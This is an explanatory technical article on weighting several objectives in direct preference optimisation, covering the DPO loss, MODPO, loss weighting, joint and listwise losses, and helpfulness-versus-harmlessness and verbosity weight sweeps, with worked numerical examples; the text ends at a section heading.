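# Weighting several objectives in direct preference optimisation: trade-offs, sharp drops and the choice of weights

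## What are direct preference optimisation and an objective weight?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method of training a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which scores responses in line with human judgements. They then adjust the language model by trial and error until its responses get high scores. DPO has the same goal but takes a single stage, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

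Developers usually want a model to meet more than one objective. For example, a chat assistant should answer questions usefully but decline to help with a poisoning. An objective weight is a number from 0 to 1 that sets one objective's share of the total; with two objectives, the other gets the rest. A higher weight on helpfulness may produce a model that scores worse on harmlessness. The lower score may come from a conflict between the objectives, from faulty training, or only from the way harmlessness was measured. Telling these apart requires some technical background, starting with the training data.

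### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred on a given objective. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Response A explains how to blot the stain and what to put on it, while response B advises calling a cleaner. Most people judging helpfulness would pick A.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams, describes this kind of imperfect agreement. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

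$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the rewards are the same. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that A is preferred is 0.82. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change this probability, and DPO depends on this property.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

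Training a model to maximise reward and nothing else tends to go wrong. A reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and a language model free to wander can settle on a handful of high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

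Here *x* is a prompt, *y* a response, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, which is the fine-tuned model from which preference training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. For each response that π produces, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref; the divergence is the average of these logarithms. The coefficient beta (β) sets how strongly each unit of divergence is penalised.

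This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by the exponential of the reward divided by beta, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling factor Z(x) is the obstacle, since computing it means summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

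$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. It cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human preference entirely through the language model's own probabilities, and training becomes an ordinary classification problem. With *y_w* for the preferred response and *y_l* for the other, the DPO loss is

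$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss applies the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model in its two ratios (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). It has no separate KL term.

The carpet example shows what beta does. Suppose the reference model gives response A a log-probability of −40 and response B one of −42. (Such low values are normal because any one whole response is very improbable.) Before the first training step, the model is identical to its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Some steps later, the model gives A −38 and B −43. A's log-ratio is now +2 and B's is −1, a difference of 3.

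With β = 0.5, the quantity inside σ is 1.5, so the model's implied probability that A is preferred is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With β = 0.1, the same change in the model gives only 0.3 inside σ, an implied probability of 0.57 and a loss of 0.55. If 82 per cent of labellers prefer A, the first model already matches that rate, while the second still has to reach a difference of 15 between its log-ratios. To match the labellers, training has to multiply the odds of A against B by about 20 when β is 0.5 and by more than three million when β is 0.1, so a smaller β allows larger changes. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

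The gradient of the loss sets the direction of each training step, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The gradient also scales each pair's contribution by the probability the current model assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.18 in the example with β = 0.5 and 0.43 with β = 0.1. Pairs the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore contribute little. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this scaling, the model could degenerate, and in the worst samples it repeated one word over and over.

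The reference model also serves as a baseline for scores. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) start every training run from this model, keep every run close to it, and compare all later scores with its scores. In such a study, an objective has "improved" if its score is better than the reference model's.

### Several objectives and a weighted sum

A pair of responses can have a different preference label for each objective. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. An accurate, step-by-step answer is helpful but also extremely harmful, so compared with a refusal, it is preferred on helpfulness and dispreferred on harmlessness. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs that have opposite labels for two objectives.

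The usual way to train on both at once is linear scalarisation, which turns several objectives into one by taking their weighted sum:

$$r = w\,r_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}$$

This combined reward replaces *r* in the KL-penalised problem above. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) set the problem up this way in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, so each weight defines its own problem and has its own best model. They list as one limitation that people's real preferences may not add up linearly.

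Suppose, as an invented example, that the methamphetamine recipe's reward is 1.5 higher than the refusal's for helpfulness and 6 lower for harmlessness. At w = 0.5, the combined difference is 0.75 − 3 = −2.25, and the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the recipe is about 0.1. At w = 0.9, the difference is +0.75 and the probability is 0.68. The sign changes at w = 0.8. Equal weights therefore do not give two objectives equal influence when one reward has a larger scale.

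DPO has no explicit reward to include in a weighted sum, so the weight has to enter its loss in another way. Zhou and colleagues' multi-objective DPO (MODPO) trains on one objective's preference pairs and brings in the other objectives through a margin from reward models.

### Trade-off, degradation and threshold

A weight sweep is a set of models trained the same way except for the objective weight. The scores below are made up and use a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better.

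| Model | Weight on helpfulness (w) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 52 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 60 | 87 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 58 | 82 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 74 | 55 |

Model 2 dominates Model 3 because it does better on both objectives. None of the three models other than Model 3 dominates another, so together they form the Pareto front of this table. No model in the table does better than one of these three on one objective without doing worse on the other.

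Model 2 scores 3 points lower than Model 1 on harmlessness but 8 points higher on helpfulness. This is a trade-off, a loss on one objective that is needed for a gain on another. Model 3 scores lower than Model 2 on both objectives. We call this degradation because the loss is not needed for any gain, as another attainable model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

A threshold is a weight around which a small change moves a score much more than the same change does elsewhere. As the weight rises in equal steps of 0.2, harmlessness falls by 3 points, then 5, then 27, so this sweep has a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. A finer sweep would be needed to locate it more precisely. The sharp fall is not in itself degradation, because Model 4 is also clearly the most helpful of the four, though the gain in helpfulness may not be worth the loss in harmlessness. Model 3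 is degraded even though it shows no sharp fall.

That definition depends on what is attainable, and a sweep contains only the models that somebody trained. If a different training method produced a fifth model with 75 on helpfulness and 70 on harmlessness, Model 4 would also count as degraded. Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish the true Pareto front from the "empirical front" of models that researchers obtain, which only approximates it.

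If both weights are above zero, an exact solution to the weighted-sum problem cannot be dominated by a model that is no further from the reference model. A model that was at least as good on both rewards and better on one would have a higher total. Model 2 can therefore dominate Model 3 only if Model 2 moved further from the reference model, training stopped short of the best solution, or the reported scores measure something other than the rewards used in training. Because of the first possibility, Zhou and colleagues treat a low KL divergence as an extra objective when they compare their method with reinforcement learning. A slightly higher reward with a much larger divergence is not clearly a better result.

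### The datasets and the evaluators

Four public datasets, two of them closely related, recur in research on objective weights. BeaverTails, from Peking University, consists of answers that a small model, Alpaca-7B, gave to deliberately provocative questions. It holds 361,903 comparisons, with helpfulness and harmlessness judged separately. Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed on about 62 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 61 per cent of the harmlessness ones. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, so much of what a model learns from these pairs is noise.

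Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF, from 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference judgements, using human and AI annotators. One part of the dataset has separate judgements for helpfulness and harmlessness. In another part, annotators weighed the two themselves and gave a single judgement, which in effect fixes the weight so that later training runs cannot vary it. Studies often use a 10,000-item version; Tsoi and Dönmez do, as does *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026).

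The other two datasets contain scores instead of comparisons. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.85 with correctness but only 0.26 with verbosity, which suggests that helpfulness might improve together with correctness more than with verbosity. For the larger *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 instructions and had GPT-4, rather than people, score them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

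Tsoi and Dönmez turn such scores into preference pairs by marking the higher-scoring response as preferred and dropping ties. This conversion loses information. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a response that wins 5 to 1 gets the same label as one that wins 3 to 2.

Most studies use reward models, rather than people, to score what a trained model writes. ArmoRM, built by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, predicts separate scores for 19 objectives, and Tsoi and Dönmez use it to score their HelpSteer and UltraFeedback models. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they use the two Beaver models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, where a lower cost is better.

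The alternative is to use a large language model as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 and checked its judgements of summaries against those of people. In the comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67 per cent of the time when its instructions included conciseness as a criterion, and the raters agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time. This is decent support for using GPT-4 as a judge on that task, although it favoured longer summaries than people did when the instructions left conciseness out. Zhou and colleagues used only automatic evaluators and list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

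The evaluators' training data also overlaps with the models' training data. ArmoRM was trained partly on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and the Beaver models on the BeaverTails family of datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore trust comparisons between models scored by the same evaluator more than they trust any absolute score.

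## Where does the weight enter the training loss?

DPO has no explicit reward to multiply by a weight, so researchers have put the weight in several other places. The choice matters because two losses with the same weight can favour different responses.

One pair of responses, A and B, is enough to show this. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's on objective 1 (helpfulness, say) and 2 lower on objective 2 (harmlessness), so the reward gaps are g₁ = +1 and g₂ = −2. The quantity *d* measures how far training has moved the model towards A. It is the log-probability of A minus that of B under the trained model, minus the same difference under the reference model. In the carpet example, *d* was 3. In ordinary DPO, the quantity inside σ, called the logit, is β·d.

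A positive *d* means training has raised the odds of A against B. The model may still write B more often if the reference model strongly favoured B.

### MODPO puts the weight on rewards

Zhou and colleagues start from the combined reward, w·r₁ + (1 − w)·r₂. The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem holds for any reward, so it holds for this one:

$$w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

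Writing this equation once for A and once for B and subtracting removes Z(x), as in DPO:

$$w\,g_1 + (1-w)\,g_2 = \beta d$$

This describes the model the developer wants, but both gaps are unknown. Preference pairs for objective 1 give information about g₁, because under the Bradley–Terry model the share of people who prefer A on that objective is σ(g₁). Solving for g₁ gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred on objective 1}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,g_2\big)\right)$$

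For g₂, Zhou and colleagues train a reward model on objective 2 and take the difference between its scores for the two responses. This is the margin, *m*. The MODPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big)\right)$$

where *d* and *m* now run from the response that objective 1 prefers to the other one. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true share of labels, which happens when the logit equals g₁. Rearranging gives β·d = w·g₁ + (1 − w)·m. If the reward model is accurate, this is the weighted sum of the two reward gaps.

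The margin has a minus sign because the labels reflect objective 1 alone, so objective 2's contribution has to be subtracted from β·d before the comparison with them. The sign does not penalise a response for being better on objective 2, though it may seem to. In the example with w = 0.5, σ(1) or 73 per cent of labels favour A. Before training, *d* is 0 and the logit is 2 × (0 + 0.5 × 2) = 2, which implies that 88 per cent of labels should favour A. Because this is higher than 73 per cent, training lowers A's odds, even though most labels favour A. It stops at β·d = −0.5, where the logit is 1 and the predicted share is 73 per cent.

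At w = 1 the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. Dividing by a small w enlarges the gradients, which can cause training problems, and at w = 0 the formula divides by zero. Tsoi and Dönmez use the margin model instead at w = 0, which is possible because it is a language model trained with DPO on the harmlessness pairs, and its log-ratios serve as the reward. In some runs they also reverse the sign of the margin, which turns a reward for longer answers into a reward for shorter ones.

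In theory, it makes no difference which objective supplies the pairs and which the margin. Zhou and colleagues tried both arrangements on their safety task, as well as two ways of building the margin model. None of the three combinations they tested was clearly better than the others.

The units of the two rewards matter more. Labels fix the scale of g₁, since a gap of 1 always means that 73 per cent prefer A. The scale of *m* depends on the reward model. If the reward model's scores were twice as large, the margin in the example would be −4 instead of −2, and A would need a weight above 0.8 instead of 0.667 to come out ahead. In Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments, both scales come from preference labels, but in their experiments on long answers to questions, the relevance and factuality rewards are +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, depending on whether it contains an error. A weight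 of 0.4 on one task is therefore not comparable with 0.4 on the other.

### Loss weighting puts the weight on probabilities

A simpler method is to compute a DPO loss on each objective's own pairs and add the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LW}} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_1) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\mathcal{D}_2)$$

Here D₁ and D₂ are the sets of preference pairs for the two objectives. This is loss weighting, which Zhou and colleagues use as a baseline. It looks like the weighted sum of rewards but produces a different model.

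The gradient shows why. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, study how to choose which labels to pay for when each pair can have a separate label for each objective. They write the expected DPO gradient for objective *k* as (q − p_k)·h. Here *q* is the model's implied probability that A is preferred, p_k is the probability that objective *k* prefers A, and *h* is a direction in the space of the model's parameters. For a given pair, *h* is the same for every objective. Adding the two gradients with weights w and 1 − w gives

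$$\big(q - w\,p_1 - (1-w)\,p_2\big)\,h$$

which is zero when q = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂. Loss weighting therefore averages the preference probabilities, while MODPO averages the rewards behind them.

In the example, p₁ = σ(1) = 0.73 and p₂ = σ(−2) = 0.12. MODPO's optimum is β·d = w − 2(1 − w) = 3w − 2, which changes sign at w = 0.667. Under loss weighting, the sign changes when the averaged probability passes 0.5:

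$$w = \frac{0.5 - 0.119}{0.731 - 0.119} \approx 0.62$$

This calculation assumes that both objectives label the same pairs, as they do in BeaverTails. The optimal values of β·d at several weights are:

| Weight on objective 1 (w) | MODPO | Loss weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.2 | −1.40 | −1.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0.65 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

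At w = 0.65, the two losses favour different responses. At w = 0.5, both favour B, but MODPO does so more strongly. With β = 0.1, it divides the odds of A over B by about 150, while loss weighting divides them by about 20.

The difference is larger when one reward gap is large. In the earlier methamphetamine example, with reward gaps of +1.5 for helpfulness and −6 for harmlessness, MODPO favours the recipe only at helpfulness weights above 0.8, but loss weighting favours it from 0.61. The probability that the recipe is preferred on harmlessness is already 0.0025 and cannot go below zero, so a harmlessness gap of −60 would barely change the average. Loss weighting therefore favours the recipe at any helpfulness weight above 0.62, no matter how harmful it is, which is a serious drawback for an objective meant to prevent rare but severe harms.

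When both gaps are small, σ is close to a straight line, and averaging probabilities gives almost the same result as averaging rewards. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach the same condition for users who disagree. They suppose that each type of user has its own rewards, and that developers pool everyone's labels and train with DPO. The mathematics is the same, with each type's share of the population in place of the objective weight. DPO then finds the policy with the best average reward only if the average of σ over the types' reward gaps is close to σ of the average gap.

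With three or more responses, the averaged probabilities usually do not fit any single Bradley–Terry model, so DPO cannot match all of them. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a response is preferred to an alternative drawn at random from the data. The ranking refers to how much training raises each response's probability relative to the reference model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying result to the mathematician Zermelo and observes that the Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over those with strong support.

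Shirali and colleagues give an example with short, medium and long summaries and three equally common types of user. One type gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives 0, 1 and 0. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But a medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either of the others, so DPO ranks it first. Loss weighting would also rank it first if the three types of user were replaced by three equally weighted objectives.

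The mix of responses in the dataset also matters. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third response from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two. More data does not solve this, because the Borda count itself depends on which alternatives the developers sampled. Two teams could therefore use loss weighting with the same objectives and w and still get different rankings.

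All of these results treat the labels as probabilities, but real datasets often have only one label per pair for each objective, so the model has to learn the probabilities from many similar pairs. If it fitted each pair separately, the averaged label would be w on a pair where the objectives disagree, and the preferred response would change at w = 0.5, whatever the size of the reward gaps. Labels computed from scores, as for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, are closer to this case because the higher-scoring response always gets the preferred label.

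Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than loss weighting at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. They suggest that learning two objectives at once from separate, noisy sets of labels may hinder loss weighting. Another possible reason is that their evaluators measured rewards, and loss weighting does not maximise a weighted sum of rewards even with perfect data.

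### The joint loss puts both objectives inside one sigmoid

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply to people seeking mental health support. The first part of the study had two objectives, empathy and safety. GPT-5, role-playing patients with different backgrounds, ranked five replies to each question on each objective. The best and worst replies formed the preference pair for that objective, so the empathy and safety pairs for a question could contain different replies.

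Alongside MODPO, they tried a loss of their own, which they call Joint-Loss DPO. For two objectives it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{joint}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2)\big)$$

where d₁ is the value of *d* for objective 1's pair and d₂ the value for objective 2's pair, each running from the preferred response to the other. The difference from loss weighting is that the sum comes before σ and the logarithm. A large success on one objective can therefore hide a failure on the other. Suppose that w = 0.5, that β·d₁ is 8 and that β·d₂ is −2, so the model has the safety pair in the wrong order. The joint logit is 3 and the loss is only 0.05, which leaves training little reason to correct the error. Loss weighting gives a loss of 1.06 for the same model, almost all of it from the safety pair.

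If the two objectives rank a pair the same way, w cancels out and the loss is ordinary DPO. If they rank it in opposite ways, the logit for the response that objective 1 ranks higher is (2w − 1)·β·d. At w = 0.5 this is always zero, so the model learns nothing from such a pair.

In the worked example, with many labels for the same pair, the joint loss changes its preferred response at the same weight as loss weighting, about 0.62. But at equal weights (w = 0.5), with independent labels for the two objectives, the three methods produce different models from the same data: the optimum β·d is −1 for the joint loss, −0.5 for MODPO and −0.30 for loss weighting. At that weight, only the labels on which the objectives agree affect the joint loss's optimum, and they reflect the sum of the two reward gaps, not the average. In Beikzadeh and colleagues' own tests, the joint loss matched MODPO on safety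 but scored lower on empathy.

### Listwise DPO mixes whole distributions

The weight can also go into the training target. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, replace pairs with lists of several responses to the same prompt. For each objective *k*, they assume a distribution p⁽ᵏ⁾ that divides a total probability of 1 among the responses in the list. They mix these distributions using a set of weights λ that add up to 1:

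$$p^{\lambda}(y_i|x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i|x)$$

Training then fits the model's own distribution over the list to this mixture:

$$P_\theta(y_i|x) = \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_i|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_j \big(\pi_\theta(y_j|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j|x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Sun and colleagues show that fitting the mixture is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of separate losses, one for each objective. With only two responses in the list, P_θ equals DPO's σ(β·d), and the method reduces to loss weighting. The preferred response in the worked example therefore changes at 0.62 again.

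With more than two responses, listwise mixing can give a different order from averaging the rewards or weighting the losses on pairs. Suppose that a list contains a blunt answer, a cautious answer and a refusal, and that each objective has a distribution giving the probability that each response is the best in the list. For helpfulness the probabilities are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and for harmlessness they are 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. With equal weights, the mixture is 0.405, 0.19 and 0.405, so the cautious answer comes last. If the rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, averaging them and converting back to probabilities gives 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24, so the cautious answer comes first. Loss weighting on pairs also puts it first, because it wins 57 per cent of comparisons with either alternative. Listwise mixing averages the probabilities of being the best response, so it can give a low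 rank to a compromise that does reasonably well on both objectives.

A model can respond to a weight at the time of use only if it receives the weight as an input, as weight-conditioned models do. Sun and colleagues vary the weights λ during training and say that users can adjust them afterwards without retraining, but their formula does not support this because P_θ depends on the prompt and the response, not on λ. The loss is also linear in λ, so drawing the weights uniformly at random gives the same expected loss as fixing them at equal values.

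Their experiments used four objectives from UltraFeedback. With equal weights, a Llama model with about one billion parameters averaged 46.2 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 45.5 to 45.8 per cent when all the weight was on one objective and 43.7 per cent with ordinary DPO. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence of how the weights affect the four objectives.

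### Weighted totals can decide the labels

Another approach uses the weight to choose the preference label before the loss is computed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes an earlier method, MO-ODPO, which trains one model for many weights by writing the weight into the prompt. MO-ODPO scores two responses on every objective, adds up the weighted scores and labels the response with the higher total as preferred. It then trains the model on that label with the ordinary DPO loss.

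In the worked example, the label changes at w = 0.667, as under MODPO, because both methods compare weighted sums of rewards. But the label shows only which total is higher. Response A's total is 1.7 lower than B's at w = 0.1 and only 0.02 lower at w = 0.66, yet the label and the DPO loss on that pair are the same at both weights. Just above 0.667, the label reverses. Across a whole dataset the change may be more gradual, since different pairs reverse at different weights.

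Reward scales matter for MO-ODPO, as they do for MODPO. Lee and colleagues list known bounds on the rewards as a requirement, which make it possible to put the objectives on a common scale.

### The data each loss needs

A developer's choice of loss may depend as much on the available data as on the optimum. The last column of the table below gives the weight at which the preferred response changes in the worked example, assuming that the same pair has a label for each objective and the model learns the true label probabilities.

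| Loss | Preference labels | Reward models | Preferred response changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | For one objective | For every other objective | 0.667 |
| Loss weighting | For every objective | None | 0.62 |
| Joint loss | For every objective | None | 0.62 |
| Listwise mixing | A distribution over the list for every objective | None | 0.62 with two responses |
| Labels from weighted totals | None | Scores for every objective | 0.667 |

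MODPO suits objectives that have a score, such as one from an automatic check for factual errors, but no preference pairs. Loss weighting could use such a score only after someone had turned it into pairs.

MODPO can work without real preference labels. Zhou and colleagues assign labels at random, so each response is equally likely to be preferred and the gap g₁ is zero. When the margin includes reward models for all the real objectives, the optimum is β·d = m, where *m* is the weighted sum of the reward models' score differences. Zhou and colleagues used this method to train for relevance, factuality and completeness together.

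The drawback of this flexibility is that errors in the reward model carry over to MODPO. At the optimum, an error in the margin changes β·d by 1 − w times its size, so it matters most when objective 1 has a low weight. If the reward model in the worked example estimated the harmlessness gap as −1 instead of −2, the preferred response would change at w = 0.5 instead of 0.667. Loss weighting avoids this source of error because it has no separate reward model, but mistakes in the harmlessness labels would still affect it.

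Training the margin model adds a stage, but developers do it only once for a whole weight sweep. Zhou and colleagues then needed about 4 GPU hours to train each MODPO model on the safety task, compared with about 14 for reinforcement learning on the same weighted reward.

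## How do the other scores move when one weight is raised?

A weight sweep gives the scores of the models that training actually produces, which may differ from the model that the loss and the weight define in theory. Comparing each model with the reference model shows whether training improved an objective, and comparing models at neighbouring weights shows the effect of raising the weight. Both scores may be above the reference model's at every weight and still fall as the weight rises.

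### The 2023 MODPO sweeps

For their safety task, Zhou and colleagues trained MODPO models with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In one version, the two Beaver models relabelled 10,000 BeaverTails items and later scored the trained models, so training and evaluation used the same rewards. At β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, raising the helpfulness weight made the models more helpful but less harmless. The results were similar when they trained on the human labels and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the reference model's. GPT-4 judged only harmlessness, because GPT-4's content policy ruled out rating the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests.

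Objectives competed less in the task of writing long answers from a source text. Here the weight *w* was on overall human preference, and the remaining weight was on relevance, factuality or completeness. Moving weight to one of these three did not reduce overall preference much. Factuality and completeness could rise together because copying passages from the source achieves both, and some models with a low *w* learned to copy.

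Zhou and colleagues tested each run every tenth of a pass through the data and plotted only the results on a Pareto front. Because the plots leave out dominated models, they don't show how often changing a weight made both scores worse.

### Five sweeps on HelpSteer

Tsoi and Dönmez list the scores of every model in their sweeps, including the dominated ones. For HelpSteer, they made the reference model by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the responses preferred for helpfulness. Each sweep combined helpfulness with one other objective. The preference pairs came from helpfulness, and the other objective entered through MODPO's margin. They ran two sweeps for verbosity, one rewarding more of it and one rewarding less.

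They trained models at helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, plus 0.9 for verbosity, with β = 0.1 throughout. Each training stage ran for 1,000 steps of eight examples, and each weight had only one run, with a single random seed. The main results use a limit of 2,048 tokens per training example, which keeps 99.6 per cent of the pairs. A limit of 512 tokens keeps about a third of them and gave weaker gains on correctness. Each model wrote one answer to each of 400 held-out prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and ArmoRM scored the answers.

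Each cell in the table below gives the mean helpfulness score, then the mean score on the other objective. Higher scores are better, except for the second score in the last column, where a lower score means a more concise answer.

| Weight on helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | More verbosity | Less verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.621 / 0.636 | 0.621 / 0.730 | 0.621 / 0.382 | 0.621 / 0.420 | 0.621 / 0.420 |
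| 0.1 | 0.702 / 0.706 | 0.703 / 0.770 | 0.626 / 0.455 | 0.618 / 0.625 | 0.573 / 0.282 |
| 0.2 | 0.699 / 0.703 | 0.692 / 0.761 | 0.626 / 0.451 | 0.606 / 0.634 | 0.582 / 0.289 |
| 0.4 | 0.683 / 0.688 | 0.697 / 0.763 | 0.646 / 0.456 | 0.608 / 0.641 | 0.628 / 0.343 |
| 0.6 | 0.675 / 0.680 | 0.676 / 0.749 | 0.635 / 0.452 | 0.602 / 0.637 | 0.684 / 0.428 |
| 0.8 | 0.668 / 0.674 | 0.676 / 0.748 | 0.653 / 0.440 | 0.619 / 0.622 | 0.696 / 0.520 |
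| 0.9 | – | – | – | 0.661 / 0.602 | 0.690 / 0.547 |

**Correctness and coherence.** Both scores are above the reference model's at every weight, so one model can serve both objectives. But in the correctness sweep, helpfulness falls from 0.702 to 0.668 even as its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.8, and correctness falls too. The model at 0.1 scores best of the five on both objectives. The best model in the coherence sweep is also at 0.1.

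Chance could account for some of this fall. Tsoi and Dönmez trained part of the less-verbosity sweep a second time with slightly different data for the margin model, and helpfulness at w = 0.1 was 0.609 instead of 0.573. That difference is as large as the whole fall in the correctness sweep. But helpfulness declines at every step of the correctness sweep, and coherence declines in much the same way. Repetitive text seems to explain a good part of the fall, because helpfulness fell only from 0.678 to 0.665 when the same models generated answers under a penalty on repetition.

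The correctness sweep also comes close to testing one objective against itself. ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores for the reference model's answers correlate at 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the human raters' scores in HelpSteer. The two mean scores are within 0.006 of each other at every weight in the sweep. An evaluator that distinguished the two qualities more sharply might find a trade-off between them.

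**Less verbosity.** Here, raising w from 0.1 to 0.9 works as a developer would expect. Helpfulness rises from 0.573 to 0.690, and the verbosity score rises from 0.282 to 0.547. Answer length, which is measured without ArmoRM, confirms the pattern. The average answer has 41 words at w = 0.1, 125 at 0.6 and 275 at 0.9, compared with 202 for the reference model.

As the weight rises, the gains in helpfulness shrink while verbosity keeps getting worse. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 improves the helpfulness score by 0.056 and worsens the verbosity score by 0.085. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 improves helpfulness by only 0.012 and worsens verbosity by 0.092. The last step, to 0.9, makes both scores slightly worse. A developer who wanted concise answers would have little reason to go beyond 0.6, where the model is about as verbose as the reference model by ArmoRM's score and clearly more helpful.

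**More verbosity and complexity.** Rewarding verbosity raised it a great deal at every weight, with average answer lengths of 429 to 645 words, but helpfulness stayed at or slightly below the reference model's until w = 0.9. Raising w from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered verbosity in this sweep but raised it in the less-verbosity sweep. This is because MODPO becomes ordinary DPO at w = 1, so both sweeps would end at the same model, and raising w moves the verbosity score towards that model's level.

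In the complexity sweep, complexity is well above the reference model's level at every weight but changes little as the weight is raised. Helpfulness improves unevenly, from 0.626 to 0.653. Tsoi and Dönmez count helpfulness as improved at only two of the five weights, although its mean is above the reference model's at all five. The three gains they leave out are between 0.005 and 0.014, presumably too small to distinguish from chance with 400 prompts. Similarly, they don't count the less-verbosity sweep as improving both objectives at any weight, though both means are better than the reference model's at w = 0.4.

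### Predicting the pattern before training

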